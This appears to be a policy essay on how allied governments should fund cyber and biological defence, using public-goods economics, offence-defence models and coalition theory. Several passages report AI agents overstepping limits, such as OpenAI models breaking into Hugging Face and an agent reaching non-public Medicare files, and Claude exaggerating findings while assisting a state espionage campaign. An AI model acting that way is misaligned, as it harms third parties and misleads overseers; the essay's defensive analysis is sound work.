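Threat reports roughly follow the sum rule. Each country sees attacks on its own networks, so its reports add to what its allies know. That shared knowledge grows more slowly than the number of reports, because several countries may describe the same campaign. An alliance should therefore measure contributions by how much new information they provide rather than by the number of reports. A small country that attackers use as a testing ground could contribute more than a large one whose agencies see the same attacks as everyone else.

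The sum rule fails when only one country can see the danger. Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities concealed the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, which prevented other countries from defending themselves. The disease spread around the world within weeks. More reports from Canada or France could not have replaced the missing report from China. The International Health Regulations then required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China broke no legal duty. Governments have since widened the rules.

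A developer can be in the same position when it alone knows what its agents have done, as OpenAI did for about three months after the Medicare intrusion. Pooling more reports from other countries would not have helped Australia.

### Smallpox and the weakest link

Disease eradication is the clearest case of a weakest-link good. As long as a disease survives in one country, it can return to all the others. In 1967 smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Rich countries had already eliminated it at home, but they kept paying for vaccination because the disease persisted abroad. Only progress in the countries where smallpox was still endemic could end that expense, however much the United States vaccinated its own population.

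The World Health Organization (WHO) led the final campaign against smallpox from 1967. It cost about $23 million a year, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. Foreign donors gave $98 million in total, and the countries where smallpox was endemic, most of them poor, spent $200 million. About a third of the foreign money was compulsory, because the WHO's member states had voted to split that part among themselves according to a fixed scale.

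The rest was voluntary and often came in kind. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the WHO's history of the campaign, records that the United States provided almost all the foreign help for programmes in western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent very large quantities of vaccine to Asia. Few donors gave cash that the WHO could spend where it chose, which matters under the weakest-link rule because the weakest place changes as the work proceeds. By 1973 only five countries still needed an intensified campaign, and Somalia recorded the last endemic case in 1977.

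Barrett estimates that eradicating smallpox saved about $1.35 billion a year, of which at least $1 billion went to developing countries and $350 million to industrial ones. The Center for Global Development calculates that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days, because it no longer has to pay for vaccination or treatment.

Barrett's chapter gives a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1, with future savings discounted at 3 per cent a year. This ratio compares the world's savings with the $98 million from foreign donors and leaves out the $200 million that the endemic countries spent. Including that spending lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. Those countries would have spent some of that money on controlling smallpox anyway, so a fair figure probably lies between the two, and few public investments have matched even the lower ratio.

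The campaign still nearly failed. Even when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa, voluntary contributions were small and slow to arrive. Barrett thinks governments did not understand how much they stood to gain. He also concludes that most countries had good reason to eliminate the disease once others had done so, but that some could not afford to. This fits Hirshleifer's result that countries have less reason to shirk when protection depends on the weakest link. Persuasion would not have been enough for the weakest countries, which needed money for vaccination teams.

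Some of the work on smallpox was "best shot", meaning that one successful effort could serve every country. A new forked needle made vaccination easier everywhere, and researchers had to establish only once whether any animal carried the disease. But the needle protected people only where it was used, and each country still had to get it to every infected district.

Containing an outbreak depends less on the country that does least than eradication does, because each country can partly protect itself. Barrett classes defence against a biological attack as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released anywhere can spread everywhere. He expects each government to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccine. Those stockpiles help even if a neighbour does nothing, so containment is better described as a weaker-link good.

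Cyber defence is unlikely to produce returns like those from eradicating smallpox. Eradication saved so much money because countries could stop vaccinating afterwards, whereas programmers keep introducing new flaws and someone has to keep installing patches. An alliance that funds the defence of a poorly protected country's networks therefore can't expect that annual expense to end.

### Installing repairs and sharing networks

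According to Jen Roberts, who directs ARPA-H's office for resilient systems, software in health care takes an average of 491 days to patch (*Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Comparing this with the 45 minutes in DARPA's final is a little unfair, because a hospital has to check that an update won't disrupt the equipment its patients depend on. But as in the nine-month example earlier, finding flaws faster leaves most of the delay in place.

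If hospitals run separate systems, each one that installs a patch reduces the number of potential victims by one, whatever the others do. But if organisations share a network or accept each other's logins, an intruder can enter through the least protected member and move on to the rest. The group's protection then depends heavily on its weakest member, and a strong member that opens its systems to a weak one can end up less safe than it was alone.

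Most AI-assisted attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, which is another reason to attend to the weak members. Woodward and Rogoyski note one of the exceptions, in which OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw on their way into Hugging Face. But an attacker with a choice will usually try a default password before an unknown flaw.

Barrett assumes that the institutions around a public good can change but its nature can't. With computer networks, allies can change the nature of the good too. If they isolate their systems from each other, a breach in one country stays there, and their protection depends less on the weakest member and more on the sum of all members' efforts. They lose some of the convenience of a shared network. For an alliance that can't afford to bring every member up to standard quickly, separating the most sensitive systems may be cheaper.

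### What allied governments share now

Recent agreements among allies mostly concern information. The table sets out what governments announced in three of them.

| Arrangement | Information | Staff | Tests | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Australia memorandum, May 2026 | Model capabilities and research findings | Exchanges possible | Common testing practice | None announced |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | Public advice, alongside existing threat sharing | None announced | None announced | None announced |
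| UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 | Capabilities, risks and sensitive reports | Exchanges to be explored | Coordinated tests to be explored | None announced |

Britain and Australia signed their memorandum in Canberra on 25 May. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' institutes will track how frontier models could be used in cyber attacks and in defence, and will research emerging risks together. Sharing this knowledge suits the best-shot rule because Britain's institute has already done a good deal of testing, and Australia can learn from the results at a much lower cost than repeating the work.

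*The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026), a statement by the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies, advises business leaders and boards to disconnect systems that needn't be online, install updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in and rehearse for a breach. The agencies say their existing sharing of threat information is critical to their collective security, but they announce no new joint work.

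Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement "light on details" and noted that it mostly restated familiar advice. CyberScoop observed that the agencies cited no classified sources for their expectation that advanced hacking capabilities would soon spread. Both points are fair, though the familiar advice is right for a weakest-link problem. But organisations with no security staff can't follow it, and the statement offers them no help.

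Britain and Canada went somewhat further on 13 October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on capabilities and testing methods, and the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The two governments will also work on common security standards and share lessons on domestic resilience. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, so neither has yet committed staff or computing time.

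Britain's institute also shares best practice with counterparts in major economies through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The department describes this as an exchange of knowledge, including testing methods, and does not mention a shared staff or budget.

Britain takes part in all four arrangements, so its institute is well placed to supply best-shot work to the other institutes. A small institute could use British results and spend its own budget on something Britain can't do for it, such as testing how models behave in its national language. Staff exchanges would also help, because visiting engineers take skills home.

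None of these announcements provides money for the least protected members, and most of the world's poorly protected countries are outside all three agreements in the table. ENISA shows that governments can pool more than information when they want to. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without frontier developers pool regional capability and invest steadily in basic security.

### Where the next part of the budget should go

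An alliance with money to spend can classify a task by asking what would happen if its strongest member doubled its effort. If every member would be safer, the task is close to best shot. If nothing would change until the slowest member acted, it is close to weakest link. If the benefit would be about the same whichever member did the extra work, it is close to a sum.

Suppose the alliance wants to protect hospitals that use the same software for patient records. To find flaws, it should pay the strongest team it can, probably a joint one, and keep a reliable second team in case the first fails. The contract should require the teams to send their findings to the software's maker, so that every hospital gets the fix. Funding a separate team in each member state would satisfy national pride, but most of the teams would find the same flaws.

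The alliance should collect warnings by paying for new information wherever it is cheapest. It might fund monitoring equipment in a country whose hospitals suffer frequent attacks, or a translator who can pass on that country's reports the same day.

Money for installing repairs should go to the worst-protected hospitals, particularly those that share networks with others. It should bring them all to a similar standard before making any one excellent. Much of it would be spent outside the countries that provide it, which is hard to defend in a national parliament, but the return the United States got from helping to eradicate smallpox is a good argument to start with. For a hospital in a country with no AI industry, the most useful item in the budget may be the salary of someone who installs updates.

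## When more spending on defence reduces harm, and when it does not

A technician whom an alliance pays to install a hospital's software updates has to keep up with attackers, who can use many of the same AI models as the alliance. If both sides double their spending, the hospital may become safer or less safe, depending partly on how much each side was already spending.

### Why attackers tend to gain first

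Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that the offence–defence balance changes as both sides invest more. Some definitions instead treat it as a fixed ratio, under which, if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled two very different conflicts, invasions by land and the search for unknown software flaws. In both, increasing investment on both sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

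More spending on defence can reduce harm by closing gaps that an attacker would otherwise use. A wall along half a border gives little protection because an invader can go round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border far more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the French defence would have done notably better if both France and Germany had spent twice as much.

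With software, the attacker benefits from a flaw only if the defender has missed it:

usable flaws = flaws attackers find × share of flaws defenders have missed

When neither side searches much, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it discovers. But a program has a limited number of flaws, so as both sides search more, the defender eventually finds most of them and the attacker has few left to use.

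Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full coverage of a point must allow the defender to stop an attack there. The defender must be able to afford full coverage of every point. At lower spending, there must be gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, the attack must do real harm if it succeeds at any point, and fail as a whole if it is stopped at every point.

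Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors packed closely enough to block every path to a ship would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, then on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and twenty get through when a hundred face a hundred. Equal growth on both sides keeps making things worse for the ship, so an alliance needs to know whether the defence it is paying for has the same problem.

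### A thousand flaws

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's software contains 1,000 flaws. Attackers who spend x units of effort find a share of 1 − e^(−x), which means that each extra unit finds fewer flaws than the last. Defenders spend the same effort and independently find and repair the same share. The number of flaws that attackers can use is then:

usable flaws = 1,000 × (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x)

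At x = 0.1, each side finds about 95 flaws and attackers can use 86 of theirs. At x = 0.69, each side finds half the flaws and attackers can use 250, the maximum. At x = 3, each side finds about 950 and attackers can use only 47.

This assumes the hospital installs every repair. If it installs 70 per cent of them, the last term in the formula becomes 1 − 0.7 × (1 − e^(−x)), and the results change a great deal.

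| Effort on each side | Share each side finds | Usable flaws, all repairs installed | 70% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 10% | 86 | 89 | 91 |
| x = 0.69 | 50% | 250 | 325 | 374 |
| x = 3 | 95% | 47 | 318 | 499 |

Installation hardly matters at low effort, because defenders have few repairs to offer, but at high effort it matters more than anything else. At x = 3, a hospital that installs 70 per cent of repairs has 318 usable flaws, compared with 47 if it installs them all. If both sides keep increasing their effort, the number falls only towards 300, because attackers eventually find every flaw and 300 repairs are never installed. If the hospital installs half the repairs or fewer, every equal increase in effort by both sides leaves it worse off.

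The alliance can use the same formula to compare two ways of spending money at x = 3. If defenders double their searching effort while attackers keep theirs the same, the number of usable flaws falls from 318 to 287. If the hospital instead installs 95 per cent of repairs, the number falls to 92.

In this model, extra defence never does harm by itself. If the hospital installs every repair and attackers stay at x = 0.69, increasing defenders' effort from 0.69 to 3 reduces usable flaws from 250 to 25. The risk comes from tools that strengthen both sides at once, which is another reason to give defenders a head start.

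The model assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If both use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders because they can repair flaws that attackers are about to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe got the same result when they allowed discoveries to overlap. The rising number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger is only weak evidence that this overlap is growing, since many may be flaws that other defenders had already fixed.

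The number of flaws isn't fixed either, because programmers keep adding code. Defenders reach the bottom row of the table only if they repair flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Counting flaws can also mislead, because an intruder may need only one. Even 47 usable flaws could be far too many, although some attacks require several in combination.

Nobody knows what x is for real software. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, because greater effort could favour attackers while greater overlap favours defenders. They were more confident that defenders would benefit in the long run, provided they could find most of the flaws in their systems. The table suggests that somebody must also install the repairs.

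### Why repairs go uninstalled

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most discussion of the offence–defence balance focuses on companies like Google, which respond to new threats by spending more on security. The rest, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication.

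Small firms have spent too little on security partly because they would probably escape notice anyway. Attacks needed skilled people at most stages, and there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. A year without an attack also gave managers no reason to increase the security budget. AI makes underspending riskier because it reduces the effort needed to attack firms that weren't previously worth a criminal's time.

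Some security failures have causes other than a lack of money, as the American credit agency Equifax found in 2017. On 6 March the maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff patched their systems within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers entered through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice the attack. Auditors had told Equifax some years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its equipment, but the company had not done so.

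When an organisation neglects its security, other people also suffer much of the harm. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through Windows computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. An organisation that considers only its own likely losses will spend too little on preventing such attacks.

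Sometimes the customer can't install a repair because the supplier hasn't provided one. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, websites could update quickly, but users of industrial control systems and other equipment with OpenSSL built in had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the repair never arrived. Paying a hospital's technician won't help with a device that no longer gets repairs, so the budget has to cover replacing it or disconnecting it from the network.

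AI can help these organisations too. Murphy and Stone accept that it might have found the server Equifax forgot, and that customers benefit when their suppliers write better code. But each organisation has its own mix of old and new systems, and connecting an AI tool to them takes money and skilled staff. Murphy and Stone's main examples are from 2017, before attackers had such tools, so their forecast of a surge in attacks is based more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement.

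Murphy and Stone recommend that governments subsidise security audits for small firms and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. A pooled budget could pay for the audits. Equifax's experience suggests attaching conditions to the money, and two of Murphy and Stone's other proposals would work well as conditions. Each organisation would have to give one senior person the authority to order security changes, and measure how long patches take to reach every machine.

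### What attackers have achieved

The best-documented real attack is GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one sequence in which the company's model, Claude, spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and carrying out an attack. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next stage. At those rates, one operator could supervise at least six intrusions at once.

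The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company also uses it to argue that defenders need Claude. Even so, the campaign fits Murphy and Stone's argument, because intrusion attempts took less human time without depending on any breakthrough in attack methods.

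AISI has measured how far models can get without human help. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated networks that a model must take over.

| AISI report | Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial controls | 3 of 10 |
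| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, a company with stronger security | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the network that Kimi K3 later completed once, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16. AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

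Zero Energy, a simulated network, offers partial evidence on whether stronger defences reduce harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network's builders gave it stronger controls and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. In March, an attempt on another simulated network, which no public model could finish, cost £65.

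These tests still had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Because the tests had no defenders, they are more realistic for a hospital with no security team than for a bank.

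Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor. The first is a lot to ask of businesses, since only about a third have a policy of patching within two weeks. Disconnecting a system is often more realistic, and it also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

Attackers are also improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the faster rate, that length would double about five times during a two-year programme to modernise a hospital's computers. The institute does not present the trend as a forecast, and only six of its test tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. Still,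 a programme designed for this year's threat will probably finish too late.

Defenders with skilled staff can use the same capabilities. Over two weeks, AISI's engineers and security teams used several frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test version of their own research platform, and fixed several real problems. Few trailing-edge organisations could run an exercise like that without outside help.

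### Biological misuse

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to future work, but their four conditions are useful for comparing biology with software. In biology, full coverage is the hardest condition to meet, because defenders have no complete list of the pathogens that someone might make, whereas a program has a limited number of flaws. Vaccines also reach people far more slowly than software updates reach computers, and the disease spreads in the meantime.

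A single successful attack can be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 100 people try to release a dangerous pathogen and defences stop each of them with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If these were attempted bank thefts, the same defences would let through one on average, which a banking system can survive. But a single release of a pathogen that spreads easily between people could cause a pandemic.

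Defenders can cut the chance of at least one successful attempt from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent either by stopping each attempt with 99.9 per cent reliability or by using prevention to reduce the number of attempts from 100 to 10. When a country already has good defences and improving them further would be very expensive, prevention may well be cheaper.

Nobody has shown that AI has brought the world to this point. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, saw early signs that small groups might use AI to create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They did not think AI yet let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, but warned that this might reflect only the technology of the time.

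In one kind of civil defence, a government pays for a distributed system that can supply countermeasures quickly. Some of this spending would be useful whatever happens with AI, since factories that can produce vaccines quickly also help against natural outbreaks. However, Generous and colleagues point out that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise. An alliance could find the expense easier to justify if its members shared the factories and used them to make ordinary vaccines between emergencies.

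### Agents that act without authority

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack effort came from a company that did not intend to attack anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models pursued the objective they had been given, and they object to saying the models had "gone rogue". They blame the people who reduced the safeguards and didn't isolate the test environment properly. They conclude that much of the near-term risk is a containment problem, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems.

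They are right about who was responsible, but containment may be harder than this suggests. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the two models that solved it found routes that nobody had planned. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the models also did original security research on their own, which the institute had not seen before. A model might likewise find a way out of a test environment that its developer believes is secure. These environments will need better isolation as models improve, and outsiders should check it before each dangerous test.

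This work is mainly the developer's responsibility. Hugging Face could strengthen its own systems, but it had no control over OpenAI's test environment. Australia likewise did not control the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal, although better access controls might have kept the agent out of non-public files.

Preventing harm from agents like these can be cheap because a developer can stop its own test, restrict what an agent may connect to, or keep people watching while it runs. A criminal, by contrast, will look for another tool after losing one. An alliance would probably get more protection by requiring developers to take these precautions than by paying every possible victim to defend against the agents.

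### Prevention or defence

The strongest argument for prevention is that some capabilities may arrive before any defence that a country can afford. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen, publishing its weights would put everyone at risk until countermeasures were ready, and patching would not shorten the wait. There is a precedent in the nuclear age, when, as Generous and colleagues note, states built a system of non-proliferation and arms control that even rival powers cooperated to maintain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would go further and halt the development of more advanced AI.

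Those who doubt prevention reply that a model is much easier to copy than a bomb. Generous and colleagues wrote that it then seemed impossible to deny people the knowledge that AI provides. Safeguards break easily, open models are not far behind closed ones, and the United States can't control what other countries release. Prevention also gets harder as the cost of matching a given capability falls, a trend Toner describes.

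The doubters have the better case on cyber attacks. Murphy and Stone observe that someone can launch a cyber attack from a laptop, without any material that a government could easily regulate. Once people can download a capable model, governments have little left to control. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, so restricting access is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to install fixes.

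Biology is different because an attacker needs more than the model. Murphy and Stone note that making a new biological weapon also requires access to a laboratory, in person or remotely. A government can inspect laboratories and control dangerous materials even after the model's weights have spread. These controls will be imperfect, but in the earlier example a measure that deterred nine out of ten attempts did about as much good as making the defences ten times less likely to fail.

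Governments would be wrong to give up on preventing biological attacks just because models spread, or to rely only on delaying the models. A year's delay is worthwhile only if they use it to build vaccine factories and tighten control of laboratories.

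## Why countries contribute too little, and which agreements hold anyway

A government that shares vaccine factories with its neighbours may hope that the neighbours will pay for them. The same temptation arises with testing AI models and repairing shared software. The damage depends on what a country loses by staying out of the agreement.

### Ten countries and one common defence

Suppose ten identical countries can contribute to a programme that finds and repairs flaws in software they all use. Every unit that anyone contributes is worth b to each country. Contributing gets harder as a country does more, because it runs out of skilled people, so a contribution of g costs g²/2. Each country's result is:

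net gain = b × (total contributions of all ten) − g²/2

A country acting alone contributes until another unit would cost more than the b it gains, which happens at g = b. If all ten countries do this, the total contribution is 10b and each country nets 10b² − 0.5b² = 9.5b².

However, each unit benefits all ten countries, so it is worth 10b to the group. If the countries agreed to count everyone's benefit, each would contribute 10b. The total would be 100b, and each country would net 100b² − 50b² = 50b², more than five times as much as without the agreement.

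But a country can do better still by cheating. If it drops back to b while the other nine keep contributing 10b, it gets 91b of defence at almost no cost and nets 90.5b². All ten have the same incentive, and if they all cheat, each nets 9.5b² again.

No court or police force can make a state keep paying. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treated this lack of enforcement as the essential feature of international environmental treaties. They must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

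To see how many of the ten would stay in such an agreement, suppose k countries join. Members count one another's benefits and contribute kb each, while outsiders contribute b each. The results are then:

member's net gain = (k²/2 − k + 10) × b²

outsider's net gain = (k² − k + 9.5) × b²

| Members | Each member nets | A member that left would net |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10b² | 9.5b² |
| 3 | 11.5b² | 11.5b² |
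| 4 | 14b² | 15.5b² |
| 5 | 17.5b² | 21.5b² |
| 10 | 50b² | 81.5b² |

A member of a group of three gains nothing by leaving. In a group of four, each member would do better outside, so three is the largest group that holds. (A country leaving the group of ten nets 81.5b² here instead of 90.5b² because the other nine stop counting its benefit and cut their contributions to 9b each. It still comes out well ahead.)

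Three members raise total defence from 10b to 16b, far short of 100b. The seven outsiders do best, with 15.5b² each. The size of the group doesn't depend on b or the number of countries, so a hundred countries with these costs and benefits would also form a group of three. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* shows that the limit holds even if countries meet repeatedly, care a great deal about the future and can make binding agreements about investment as well.

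Real treaties are much larger than this. Harstad reports that environmental agreements have 25 members on average, and economists have called the mismatch a paradox. Allowing for differences between countries doesn't obviously resolve it. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled two types of country that suffer differently from pollution and found that stable groups were still very small. But the number three depends on this particular pattern of costs and benefits. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), Barrett found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others.

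Harstad offers one explanation for large agreements. Suppose a climate treaty limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. Countries invest little when a new round of bargaining is close, because a country with more clean technology will have to accept deeper cuts. If a member leaves, the others sign a short agreement and wait for it to return. Investment then falls, which also hurts the country that left. Under some conditions, the threat of a short agreement is enough to keep every country in.

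The threat works only if members choose the treaty's length after they know who has joined. If the length is fixed in advance, the agreement is again limited to three members. States negotiating over AI could easily copy this feature by leaving the duration blank until the list of signatories is final. It is doubtful that the rest of the mechanism would carry over, because it requires technology costs to fall within a moderate range that nobody has estimated for AI defence.

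### What happens when outsiders get nothing

If the ten countries can deny outsiders any benefit from their work, a country that leaves has only the defence it provides for itself. It contributes b, gains b², pays 0.5b² and nets 0.5b². Each member of the full group nets 50b², so no country leaves. The club can also start small, because even two members on their own would net 2b² each.

Partial exclusion can be enough to keep members from leaving. If outsiders get a share s of the benefit from members' work, a country that leaves the group of ten nets 81s × b² + 0.5b². This is less than the 50b² it nets by staying, as long as s is below about 61 per cent. A club can therefore let everyone install its software repairs and still hold together, provided that what it reserves for members, such as early access to models and confidential warnings, makes up at least two-fifths of the value of its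 work.

However, an excluded country becomes a weak link. It loses the warnings and contributes b instead of 10b, so it is less safe, and part of that danger spreads to the members through shared networks or infectious disease.

This also makes the threat hard to believe. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that a business gains when a competitor goes bankrupt, but an alliance usually loses when it drives out a member. A government that understands this can refuse to pay and expect to receive the repairs anyway. A defensive club is better off withholding something that outsiders want but don't need for their safety, such as research computing or the right to bid for its contracts.

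### Who pays for an alliance

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that each ally spends whatever suits its own interests. In their example, Big Atlantis values defence more than its ally, Little Atlantis, does. Big Atlantis buys as much as it wants. If that is more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any. The imbalance is less extreme when Olson and Zeckhauser allow for each country's other spending needs, but the larger ally still pays more than its share.

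Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on the 14 NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. The United States, with by far the largest economy, spent 9 per cent of its gross national product on defence, while Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and it was statistically significant. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, which Olson and Zeckhauser attributed to military objectives that its allies did not share.

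The same pattern appeared in payments to the United Nations, where larger countries came closer to paying their full quotas. For foreign aid, one data set strongly supported the theory, while the result from another fell just short of statistical significance.

Olson and Zeckhauser argued that if small allies pay little because it suits their interests, American diplomats who lecture them about fairness will mostly cause resentment. They recommended changing the incentives by having allies split the cost of each additional unit of defence. NATO already did this for shared supply depots and pipelines, and its larger members paid a smaller share of those costs than of the cost of the main forces. But most of the depots stood in the smaller countries, which eventually owned them, so this is weaker evidence for cost-splitting than it looks.

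If each of the ten countries pays only a tenth of the cost of its own contribution and the other nine split the rest, the next unit costs it g/10 instead of g. It therefore contributes until g/10 = b, or g = 10b, so each country provides the full cooperative amount out of self-interest. Cost sharing doesn't solve the problem of getting countries to join, since an outsider still benefits without paying. It also gives members a reason to inflate their expenses, so the alliance has to audit them.

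Later research added that military spending also produces benefits that only the spender enjoys. Recent NATO figures fit this account better than the original theory. According to ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), the allies spending the largest shares of national income this year are Lithuania at 5.33 per cent, Estonia at 5.11, Latvia at 4.92 and Poland at 4.68. The United States is spending a little over 3 per cent. The Baltic states have small economies, but they border Russia and so have a strong reason to spend regardless of what their allies do.

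NATO has also relied on pledges. Its defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence, and its leaders repeated the commitment in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. NATO (2026) reports that the European members and Canada raised their combined defence spending from 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2014 to 2.3 per cent in 2025. In 2025 the allies set a new target of 5 per cent by 2035, made up of 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for related spending, which includes protecting networks and critical infrastructure.

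In March 2026, NATO announced in its annual report that every ally had reported meeting the 2 per cent target for 2025. ICDS found in July that the revised figures were 1.86 per cent for Czechia, 1.57 for Slovenia and 1.48 for Albania. DW listed ten members, including Italy, Spain and France, whose original figures were between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent. Governments seem to have tried to spend no more than the target required.

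Even so, ICDS expects the European members and Canada to provide 42.7 per cent of NATO's spending in 2026, up from 30.3 per cent in 2021. The pledges probably helped by giving defence ministers a number to use in budget arguments. But most members took years to act on the 2 per cent figure, and spending rose fastest when Russia looked more dangerous and American support less certain.

The 1.5 per cent is the most relevant part of the new target for AI defence because it can include spending on network security. ICDS notes that NATO's official figures leave it out, so an ally could miss this part of its commitment without the shortfall appearing in those figures. A spending target is also a poor measure of weakest-link work, because a country can spend 5 per cent of its income and still leave its hospitals' software unpatched.

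### COVAX and the better offer outside

In 2020 the WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic research fund CEPI set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Governments would combine their orders to gain bargaining power and spread the risk that any one vaccine failed. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those going to 92 poorer economies.

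Many rich governments supported COVAX while signing contracts directly with manufacturers, often before COVAX had the money to place large orders. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in January 2022, when many rich countries were already giving third doses, and had reached nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023. Export restrictions in India, home of its main supplier, also slowed its deliveries.

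When rich countries bought vaccines directly instead of through COVAX, the shared purchasing pool, they did more damage than ordinary free riding. Doses, unlike software repairs, were scarce in 2021, so each direct contract put a rich country ahead of the pool in the queue. COVAX did not penalise this, and a government that used both routes was safer than one that relied on the pool alone.

Those governments could reasonably defend what they did. They answered to their own voters, and their early orders encouraged manufacturers to build capacity before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It is too much to expect ministers to wait in line for a pool's vaccines while their citizens die.

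States that pool their bargaining over AI could run into the same problem, because the computing power for running frontier models is limited too. If twenty governments negotiate jointly with a developer for defensive access, the richest can sign its own contract and take capacity the others were counting on. The pool would need to sign first and offer its richest members something they can't buy from a developer. Warnings from the other members might be enough.

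### When everyone fears the same cliff

Some disasters happen all at once when a limit is crossed. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries know where the limit is and badly want to avoid crossing it, the threat of disaster is enough to enforce an agreement, because a country that cuts its contribution brings the disaster on itself as well as on everyone else.

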